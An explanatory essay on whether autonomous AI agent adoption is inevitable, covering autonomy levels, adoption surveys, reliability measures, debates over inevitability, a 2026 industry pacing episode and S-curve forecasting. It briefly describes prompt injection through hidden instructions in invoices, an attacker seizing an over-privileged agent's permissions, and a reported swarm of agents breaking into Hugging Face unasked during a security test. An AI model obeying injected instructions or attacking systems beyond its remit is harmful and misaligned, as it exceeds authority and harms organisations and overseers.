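# Is AI agent autonomy inevitable? Adoption forecasts with security readiness as a constraint

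## What counts as an autonomous agent and as adoption

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools to reach a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, run computer systems, write software and handle purchasing. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve or step in. Many forecasts about AI assume that organisations will keep raising that level, whether or not the agents are dependable or can be secured. This assumption is hard to test because people use "agent" for anything from a chatbot to a system that moves money unattended, and "adoption" for anything from having an unused software feature to reorganising a company.

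### Agents and chatbots

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide, gives a workable official description of an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with its counterparts in the other countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). In this description, an agent is built around an AI model, usually a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Developers connect the model to tools it can operate (such as a web browser or a payments system), to outside data, to a memory and to a planning routine that breaks a goal into steps. An organisation then grants the agent privileges, meaning permissions to read, change or send things in its systems.

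A chatbot can run on the same model as an agent. If someone asks a chatbot about an overdue invoice, it drafts an email that a person reads and decides whether to send. An agent with access to the accounts can find the purchase order, compare the amounts and make the payment. Someone may still catch a mistake in the chatbot's draft, but the agent may have already sent the money by the time anyone notices its mistake.

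An agent's privileges therefore matter as much as its model. The agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs record these actions as the trusted agent's.

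### Five levels and one invoice

The agencies' description does not specify how much an agent does on its own. The most useful scale for that is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Its five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. The essay treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability (how well the agent performs) and agency (what its tools let it do). For example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

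The essay's running example is a research report. A supplier's invoice works as well, and more can go wrong with it. Suppose a wholesaler receives an invoice for €18,400, and the model, tools and bank access stay the same throughout.

At level 1, the accounts clerk is the operator. The clerk opens the invoice, looks up the order and decides whether to pay. The agent acts only when the clerk asks or approves, perhaps by pulling out the bank details or suggesting a ledger code.

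At level 2 the clerk is a collaborator who divides the job with the agent. The agent checks the invoice against the purchase order while the clerk rings the supplier about a missing delivery note. The clerk can rewrite the agent's plan, correct its entries or take over its share of the work at any time.

At level 3 the agent runs the job and the clerk acts as a consultant. The agent finds a 4% surcharge and asks whether anyone agreed to it. The clerk can answer, ask for changes or pause the work, but may no longer be able to edit the entries directly.

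At level 4 the clerk is an approver who accepts or rejects the agent's finished proposals. The agent matches the invoice, resolves the surcharge question by interpreting the contract itself, and prepares the payment. It turns to the clerk only when it is stuck, lacks a password, or reaches an action listed as needing consent, such as any payment above €10,000.

At level 5, the clerk is an observer and the agent pays. If the bank details don't match the supplier's record, the agent looks for another way to confirm them and carries on. The clerk can read the activity log, but can only intervene with an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

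Two things complicate any forecast. First, a company can operate at more than one autonomy level at once. With a €10,000 threshold, the wholesaler's agent works at the approver level for large bills and close to the observer level for small ones. Second, the formal level can overstate the supervision. The essay lists rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem for approvers. A clerk who clicks "yes" on 300 invoices a day is not reviewing much, so an agent formally at level 4 is in practice nearer to level 5, though the clerk can still be blamed for its mistakes.

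### From invention to diffusion

AI agents may be able to pay invoices well before businesses commonly use them to do so. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a paper with fellow Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan divides this process into four stages, each measured differently. The first is invention, a new method or capability such as a language model that can read invoices, which researchers measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The second is a product, such as an accounting package built on the model, which they measure with uplift studies that compare people who have the product with people who don't. The third is early adoption, which surveys measure, and the fourth is adaptation, which shows up in economic statistics, if anywhere.

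Adoption is the decision of one person or organisation to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of that technology through an economy as adoptions add up and people reorganise work around it. The wholesaler adopts the package when it starts using it. Diffusion is well advanced once thousands of firms have done the same and changed who may authorise spending and what their auditors check.

The gap between the two can be very wide. Narayanan's example, now dated, is that 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like), but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion" and use doctors as an example. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that figure includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked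 a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

### Four things that people call adoption

Surveys about agents run together at least four situations. An organisation may own software that has an agent feature in it. It may be running a pilot, which is a trial with few users or limited data. It may have an agent in production, meaning in live everyday work. Or it may let an agent act without review, so that nobody checks an action before it takes effect. (This last is a looser standard than the observer level, since staff may still be able to step in or reverse a payment afterwards.)

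The wholesaler shows how far apart these are. An update to its accounting software adds an "invoice agent". A clerk lets it fill in payment forms and approves every payment by hand. The finance director can say yes if asked whether the company uses AI agents, but has to say no if asked whether any agent acts without review. The company has run no pilot, and whether the feature counts as an agent in production depends on how broadly one reads the word "agent". The company has arguably made no decision about agents, yet it is an adopter in one survey and a non-adopter in another.

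Published figures roughly fit this pattern. At the high end, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported a survey of 500 senior executives in which 65% said their organisations already use agents. The survey came from CrewAI, which sells software for building them. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, also a software vendor's report, is more informative because the company asked what the supposed agents do. Of 740 executives at firms with over $1 billion in revenue, 51% reported agents in live production. (A chart in the same report gives 76%, apparently because it includes firms in "initial production".) Only 24% had deployed a system that carries out tasks autonomously, including the 10% with several agents working together. The rest mostly had assistants and fixed workflows. Just 13% of the executives said they could easily tell a real agent from an assistant or a chatbot,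 so answers to surveys that don't define "agent" deserve some suspicion.

"In production" also covers a wide range of deployments. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that 44% of organisations had agents in production in selected departments and 23% had enterprise-wide integration in some areas. The consultancy McKinsey instead asks whether organisations are "scaling" agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reported that 40% of large organisations and 22% of smaller ones were doing so, while nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly used AI of some kind.

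Figures for agents acting without review bear most directly on autonomy and are the hardest to establish. In an industry survey reported by PPC Land, 4% of teams let agents act without human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported 56%. Both could be right, because Plumb's figure covers only organisations that already deploy autonomous agents, concerns "certain" changes to live systems, and includes organisations that are still building towards this within a year. Plumb's figure was 75% in the previous month's survey. Practice does not usually change that fast, so some of the drop probably comes from differences in who responded.

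In ChapsVision's survey, the share of firms running agents without human review depends on what counts as review. Automated evaluation is the main check at 10% of respondents' firms, and 2% have no formal process, which would put the share at 12%. Another 19% rely on monitoring dashboards and 16% on spot checks. ChapsVision counts both as human oversight, although under either one most actions take effect before anybody looks. If those firms are counted as not reviewing their agents, the share rises to 47%.

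An adoption rate also depends on whether it is a share of firms or of workers, and on the wording of the survey question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note about AI in general, compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, and about 41% of workers used generative AI at work. About 54% of the labour force worked at firms that used large language models, and 78% at firms that used any kind of AI. Much of the spread comes from firm size, because companies with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce and adopt AI the most. When the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, reported adoption in manufacturing rose by 159%.

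Adoption rates can also differ between firms and their workers. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some of the difference is probably shadow AI, which is AI that employees use without their organisation's approval.

Adoption figures also depend on whether a survey counts users or uses. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of financial firms used AI. The Stack reported from the same survey that only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. These figures are two years old and are useful mainly as a warning that forecasts of "75% adoption" and "2% autonomy" could describe the same industry in the same year.

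### Capability, reliability and security

Whether an organisation should move an agent from the approver level to the observer level depends more on the agent's reliability than on its capability. Capability is what an agent can achieve, which developers usually report as an average success rate on a benchmark. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the agent succeeds.

Take two agents that each handle 80% of invoices correctly. One always succeeds on 80 of the wholesaler's 100 kinds of invoice and always fails on the other 20. The other has an 80% chance on every kind. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates them. Run each task many times, call the success rate on that task *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that always does the same thing scores 1, and one that succeeds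 half the time on every task scores 0. The first of the wholesaler's agents scores 1, and the company can send the 20 difficult kinds to a clerk and leave the rest alone. The second scores 0.36, and the clerk has to check everything. (An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it.)

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions shift, for instance when a supplier changes its date format or a database times out. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that "90% sure" means right nine times in ten. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks its constraints and how much damage follows. They keep safety out of the overall score because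 an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes agent failures as mostly harmless, with a few catastrophes. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

They did not test deliberate attacks, and an agent that is dependable in ordinary use may still obey a hostile instruction hidden in an invoice, an attack called prompt injection. An organisation has security readiness for an agent if it has the access controls, monitoring, testing and recovery procedures that the agent's level of autonomy requires. A company may be ready for an agent that drafts payments but not for one that makes them.

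The more familiar part of the problem is patching flaws in the ordinary software that agents run on and connect to. Patching capacity is the number of flaws an organisation or software maintainer can fix in a given time, including testing and installing the fixes. When new flaws appear faster than that, the backlog grows.

### The question

The claim that companies will adopt AI agents is already true if the wholesaler's software update counts, but it is a bold prediction if adoption means observer-level agents throughout the economy. A checkable claim has to specify the autonomy level, the share of firms, workers or uses, the date, and the conditions on reliability, security readiness and patching. For example, a forecaster could estimate what share of firms with at least 250 employees will, by the end of 2028, let an agent pay suppliers without anyone checking first, if the number of firms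 able to secure such an agent grows no faster than it does today.

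## The argument that autonomous agents are inevitable

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, has published a bold case for inevitability. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that somebody will build agents that replace workers, because these agents will be useful in ways that tools for helping workers cannot match. They therefore see a false choice in the common hope that developers will build such tools instead of agents. In their view, people can only decide whether to speed up the development of agents or wait for others to build them. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

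Knowing that the water gets there doesn't tell a forecaster when. "Inevitable" can mean at least four things when people say it about autonomous agents:

- Somebody will invent them.
- Most organisations will adopt them eventually.
- Most organisations will adopt them by a stated date.
- Organisations will adopt them however unreliable or insecure they are.

Companies already sell agents that can act without approval, so whether such agents can be invented is no longer in question. The other three claims are separate. Someone can be sure that agents will eventually pay most of the world's invoices and still think it absurd to expect this by 2028. Another person might expect it by 2028 only because they expect the agents to be dependable by then.

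The Mechanize essay argues that full automation will be invented and eventually adopted. It gives no date and grants that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". It also predicts that AI will assist workers rather than replace them in the short run, because its abilities are still limited. The essay therefore doesn't support a 2028 forecast or the view that security won't matter.

### Telephones, street grids and wheels

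The essay opens by arguing that inventions tend to appear soon after their ingredients do, often from more than one inventor. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries were what needed explaining. As a recent example, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

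This is good evidence that no single laboratory could have prevented agents by refusing to build them. It is weaker evidence that people promptly build whatever is possible, because a list of double inventions leaves out everything that nobody invented. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, points to some long gaps. The ancient Greeks built a geared computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. (Both gaps come from times when few people built machines and news travelled slowly. They are not much of a guide to a field where thousands of researchers read one another's papers within days.)

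The essay also bases a historical argument on societies that had no contact with each other. Aztec civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived, yet it also had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials, professional soldiers and the number zero. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of octopuses and people, which evolved separately but work in much the same way. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies facing it end up with that solution.

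Drago's best reply concerns the wheel, which the essay lists among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, although the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of which ran almost straight for over sixty miles. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people can push a barrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. Whichever explanation is right, people had the wheel and did not put it to its most obvious use, perhaps because they lacked a suitable animal or a reason to bother. Similarly, an agent that can pay invoices may go unused if no auditor will accept it.

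Everyone in Mexico City uses wheels now. Drago anticipates this answer and calls it unfalsifiable, since a believer in inevitability can always ask for more time. That is a fair complaint about any claim without a date, but it weakens the case for eventual adoption less than Drago suggests, because wheels, bureaucracies and good concrete did eventually spread. Still, a forecaster who expected them several centuries too early was wrong.

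### Reactors, bombs and clones

Barnett and colleagues next argue that people cannot hold back a technology that gives its users a large advantage. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers, but Protestantism still grew. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a back door. That policy collapsed within five years. These controls all failed, but five years is a long time in AI forecasting, and a restriction on agents that began today and took as long to collapse would last past 2028.

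Two technologies seem to be counterexamples. Americans nearly gave up on nuclear power, and human cloning stopped worldwide. The essay argues that using less nuclear power cost Americans little because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams generate power at about the same price. It says the proper test is a technology without a substitute, such as nuclear weapons.

This is a good answer, but the nuclear power example then suggests that restraint would work for some uses of agents and fail for others. An agent at the observer level, which pays invoices with nobody checking, has a very close substitute in the same agent with a clerk approving its payments. Where payments are large and approvals are cheap, the supervised version works about as well and costs nearly the same, so by the essay's own reasoning a company or regulator could insist on supervision without much difficulty. Where a system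 makes thousands of small decisions an hour, as in screening card payments for fraud, nobody can approve each one, so there is no close supervised substitute.

Nuclear weapons are a poor example of a technology that spreads regardless of danger. Governments developed them quickly, but only nine states have them, human control over their use is unusually tight, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. They are not a great model for agents either, because bombs need scarce material that inspectors can look for, while anyone with a decent computer can copy software.

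The essay says it is too early to draw conclusions from human cloning, which became feasible only about a generation ago and would take decades to give anybody an advantage. This seems right, and it makes cloning weak evidence that people could resist agents, whose buyers expect savings within months. But the essay has now set aside reactors because they had substitutes and clones because their benefits are slow to arrive, so its rule covers only technologies whose advantages are quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable. Drago objects that if people do manage to restrain a technology, the rule's defenders can decide afterwards that the technology's advantage was never decisive.

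One way to avoid this problem is to measure the advantage before checking whether people gave it up. For agents, that would mean measuring how much better an unsupervised agent does a particular job than a supervised one, which the essay doesn't attempt.

Drago's preferred example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power before they were economic because they could see the damage fossil fuels were doing, and renewables now compete on cost. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means deliberately bringing forward the less harmful technology. Barnett and colleagues could reply that renewables spread once they became cheap, so economic incentives decided the outcome. That is partly right, but subsidies helped make renewables cheap, and without them this would have happened later. Much of the disagreement is about which cases count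 and over what period to judge them, so more facts about AI would not settle it.

### The clerk as a bottleneck

Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to illustrate the economic argument for agents, which does not depend on history. A worker with a vacuum cleaner, or even a robotic arm, still has to be in the room. A robot that cleans by itself removes that limit, so its owner can send a thousand robots into a thousand rooms without hiring anyone. They think the same logic applies to virtually every job, so full substitutes for workers will outcompete tools that only help workers. They add that any country that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall behind those that do.

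Gwern Branwen made an older version of this argument in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Some people had suggested building only "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave people to act, as a safety measure. Branwen thought this arrangement would not last, partly for economic reasons. A person who must read and approve every suggestion is slow and expensive, and adds less as the AI improves, so an owner gets more done by removing that person.

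Branwen also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools. An AI that can act can choose what data to learn from, what to look up, which calculations to run and when to stop. Even a system that only answers questions would answer them better if it could do these things. Today's chatbots support this argument, since they search the web and run code before they reply. But it justifies giving AI more tools and more control over its own thinking, not letting it act without approval. An agent can run a thousand searches on a supplier and then wait for the clerk to approve the payment.

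The wholesaler should keep the clerk only if the checks save more than they cost. In an invented example, the clerk earns €30 an hour and needs three minutes to check a payment, so each check costs €1.50. One clerk can approve at most 20 payments an hour, and so remains a bottleneck however fast the agent becomes. If the clerk catches one wrong payment in every 1,000 checked, and a wrong payment costs the company €2,000, each check saves €2 on average and the company should keep it. If a better agent makes half as many mistakes, each check saves only €1 and the company should drop it.

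More generally, dropping the check pays when *q* × *L* < *c*, where *q* is the probability that the check catches an error on a given invoice, *L* is the average loss from such an error, and *c* is the cost of checking. As agents improve, *q* falls and more tasks meet this condition, starting with those where errors cost the least. This supports eventual adoption, but it counts against the idea that companies will adopt agents however unreliable they are, because a sensible company will keep the clerk if the agent is bad. An error rate measured in ordinary use is also no longer a good guide to the risk once an attacker finds a hidden instruction that makes the agent pay a false invoice, because the attacker can send it a hundred times.

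In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will push companies to give AI agents more autonomy. Natural selection needs only variation, some form of inheritance, and differences in success, and he argues that AI agents meet these conditions. They differ from one another, developers base new versions on the ones that worked, and the market rewards whatever makes money. Companies that hand over more decisions to agents outcompete cautious rivals, who must then copy them or shrink, so autonomy can increase even if nobody wants it to.

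How far competition rewards recklessness depends on who bears the losses from failures, and how soon. If an insecure agent quickly loses a company its own money, the company is at a disadvantage. If customers bear the loss, or the loss is a rare disaster that comes years later, a careless company can outcompete careful ones in the meantime. Hendrycks's argument therefore supports the claim that organisations will adopt unreliable agents, at least where the losses fall on others or come late. The bypass share, meaning the share of organisations that want agents, can't yet secure them and deploy them anyway, measures how common this is. Hendrycks wrote the paper as a warning, and its proposed remedies, including limits on what agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation, would be pointless if the outcome were fixed.

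Drago thinks competition could also favour tools, because people whose jobs are at risk will pay a lot for technology that keeps them useful, just as people who eat too much pay for weight-loss drugs. However, employers buy most workplace software, and an employer deciding whether to give a clerk better tools or do without the clerk has different interests from the clerk. Drago also concedes that the market for such tools may shrink once enough customers have lost their jobs, and so wants people to build them now.

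### Who sets the autonomy level

The Knight Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* holds that autonomy is a design choice. If so, a more capable agent need not be more autonomous. The essay also doubts that the observer level is worth its risks in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody steps in. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent and uncorrected errors, will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The essay makes exceptions for closed environments such as simulations, where mistakes stay inside, and for tasks so complex that human help makes the result worse.

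Those who think autonomous agents are inevitable could reply that competition for customers limits developers' design choices. If one company's agent stops to ask and a rival's doesn't, buyers in a hurry may pick the rival. The Knight essay shows that a capable agent need not be autonomous, but this does not reduce the commercial pressure to make it so.

One of its proposals does address that pressure. An independent body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with given tools in a given setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the tools or the setting. If insurers, large customers or the law required certificates, cautious developers would no longer lose sales to careless ones. Without such a requirement, careless developers seem to have little reason to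 apply.

The essay also proposes a test that would help with the measurement missing from the Mechanize argument. Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen score, they let a person approve or reject its actions, then let the person give advice, and continue lowering the agent's level of autonomy until it passes. The result shows how little human involvement the agent needs to do the job well enough. A company could use this test to see what its clerk contributes.

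Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took a harder line in their 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that agents which leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

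Barnett and colleagues could accept everything said about risk and still reply that an argument about what people should not do doesn't predict what they will do. That is logically correct, but people act on their views about what they should do, and sometimes those views become purchasing rules or laws, as they did with cloning. Mitchell and colleagues give a reason for such rules but don't show that anyone will adopt them. Their worry became less abstract in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself during a security test, though nobody had asked them to attack it.

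### An attempt to slow down

That incident helped produce the closest thing to an experiment on whether the AI industry can choose its own pace. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the swarm that attacked Hugging Face had been dangerous mainly because of its intentions, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar intentions could take over the entire internet.

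The plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the other two steps required cooperation from others. Amodei said explicitly that pacing progress did not mean halting it.

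Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded with endorsements within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

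Two of the objections bear directly on inevitability. The first concerns China. Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, since a longer delay would let those rivals pull ahead. This is the Mechanize argument about nations, but with a specific, short limit on the delay. Karpf (2026) raised the second objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agreed that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation changes what companies find profitable, but did not want the industry to set its own pace, least of all under the guidance of the company that was winning the race.

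The government largely left oversight to the industry. On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, could sign it without changing their position.

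METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The figure is uncertain; *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. The findings show how fast the company was going when it promised to slow down, but not that pacing failed, because METR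 was finishing its review before Anthropic had slowed anything.

METR's work also weakens one of Drago's more hopeful arguments, that talented researchers are so scarce they can steer AI by choosing what to work on. Drago cites a researcher who turned down $1 billion from Meta and reportedly accepted $1.5 billion. But METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, a researcher who refuses to take part will slow AI progress less than before.

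Anthropic announced its first concrete delays on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but proposed laws that would include speed limits on self-improvement. The company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei considered this a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require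 a wait of 60 to 90 days.

If Anthropic really is moving at twice its old speed, and the six-week delay stops all progress, which surely overstates its effect, the company would still make 2 × 46 = 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old speed in a year, or about 1.8 times as much as before. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that 85 would have been more accurate.

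A leading developer can choose to delay by six weeks, even in a close race and with no law requiring it. Developers therefore have some control over timing, but six weeks is far too short a delay to change a forecast that runs to 2028. No developer has tried delaying for a year, so it is unknown whether one could.

Companies that buy agents face different pressures. A wholesaler deciding whether to let software pay its suppliers is competing with other wholesalers, and keeping a clerk to do the job would not make it lose a race with China. Amodei's three steps concern how companies build and test models, and leave customers free to decide how much an agent may do unsupervised. Developers, meanwhile, are making it easier for customers to give agents more autonomy. Basu reported that on the day OpenAI signed the accord, it also unveiled a range of products designed to make AI more persistent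 and independent.

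## How adoption and timeline forecasts are built

Economists and marketing researchers usually describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve. A few organisations adopt it first, many others follow quickly, and growth slows as fewer are left to adopt it. A forecaster must estimate where the curve will level off and how fast it will get there. Both estimates should depend on whether agents work and whether companies can secure them, but the best-known forecasts of agent adoption rarely explain how.

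### Two formulas for an S-curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *c* exp(−*gt*))

*A*(*t*) is the share of organisations that have adopted by time *t*, and exp is the exponential function. *K* is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. *g* is the growth rate, and *c* sets the starting point, since *A*(0) = *K*/(1 + *c*). Adoption reaches half its ceiling at *t* = ln(*c*)/*g*, and its growth slows from then on.

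While adoption is far below the ceiling, the formula is approximately (*K*/*c*) exp(*gt*). Early data therefore show the growth rate and the ratio of *K* to *c*, but give very little information about *K* itself. For example, two invented forecasts of the share of wholesalers that let agents pay invoices unchecked could have ceilings of 90% (*c* = 44, *g* = 0.80 a year) and 30% (*c* = 14, *g* = 0.88 a year).

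| Year | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 89% | 30% |

The curves are 0.3 percentage points apart after two years, a gap few surveys could detect, but after ten years one forecaster expects three times as many adopters as the other.

The speed of adoption is also hard to judge from early data. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology criticises a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million, so the early figure mostly reflected how many people were curious to try it.

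Frank Bass published a second formula in 1969, for consumer durables. It gives a reason for the S shape. Among those who will eventually adopt but haven't yet, the rate of adoption at any moment is *p* + *q* × *A*/*K*. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the rate at which they adopt regardless of what others do, perhaps after a sales pitch. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how much more likely they become to adopt as others do. This gives:

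*A*(*t*) = *K* (1 − exp(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) exp(−(*p* + *q*)*t*))

If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.5, future adopters at first adopt at a rate of 2% a year. Once half of them have the technology, the rest adopt at 27% a year. The competitive pressure that Hendrycks described would appear as a large *q*, and the claim that nearly everyone will adopt eventually as a *K* close to 100%. Early data again do little to determine *K*. At the very start the formula is roughly *pKt*, so a ceiling of 90% with *p* = 0.02 looks the same as a ceiling of 30% with *p* = 0.06.

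Both formulas also keep the ceiling fixed and allow adoption only to rise. They cannot represent a company that tries an agent and switches it off, or one that cannot safely use an agent this year but could next year.

### Reliability as a variable

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, propose a curve for AI agents that can fall as well as rise:

*A*(*t*) = *N*₀ exp(−*αt*) + *U*max (1 − exp(−*βt*))

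The first part is novelty. *N*₀ is the use an agent gets because it is new, and *α* is how fast that use fades. The second part is usefulness, which grows towards the ceiling *U*max at rate *β*. Total use dips before recovering if novelty fades faster than usefulness grows, or more exactly if *α* > *β* and *αN*₀ > *βU*max.

Alpay and Alpay derive the ceiling, *U*max, from the value of giving each task to an agent. That value is *Rv* − (1 − *R*)*C*, with further deductions for the time the task takes and for switching between programs. *R* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *v* is the value of a success, and *C* is the loss from a failure. In their model, users eventually give the agent every task with a positive value, and *U*max is the share of tasks that qualify. The speed *β* rises with the same value, so greater reliability raises both the ceiling and the speed.

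Ignoring time and switching, a task qualifies when the agent's success rate *R* is greater than *C*/(*v* + *C*), where *v* is the value of a success and *C* is the cost of a failure. If a success is worth €5 and a failure costs €50, the agent must succeed more than about 91% of the time. If a failure costs €2,000, it must succeed more than 99.75% of the time. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time is therefore good enough for the first task but not the second, however many rival companies adopt it. This calculation is a better way to set an adoption ceiling than choosing one by feel.

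The model wrongly uses the same cost of failure for an agent and a chatbot, even though a person reads the chatbot's draft before paying an invoice. This makes a somewhat more reliable agent look better when failures are expensive. Suppose the agent is right 98% of the time and the chatbot 95%. If every mistake costs €2,000, the agent loses an average of €40 per invoice and the chatbot €100. But if the person's review reduces the average cost of a chatbot mistake to €50, the chatbot loses only €2.50 per invoice and is the better choice.

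The field evidence is also weak. Alpay and Alpay report that their curve fits better than the logistic or Bass curves on 18 months of data from a document-analysis tool used by 1,200 workers at an unnamed company. They put the low point in use at about week 18, but entering their published estimates (*N*₀ = 22.5, *α* = 0.045, *U*max = 33.2, *β* = 0.028) into their own formula puts it at week 5, with use falling only from 22.5 to 22.3. A 12-week trial with 850 users found that usefulness grew about twice as fast when the tool was deeply integrated into users' existing software. This is evidence about convenience, but the trial did not vary reliability.

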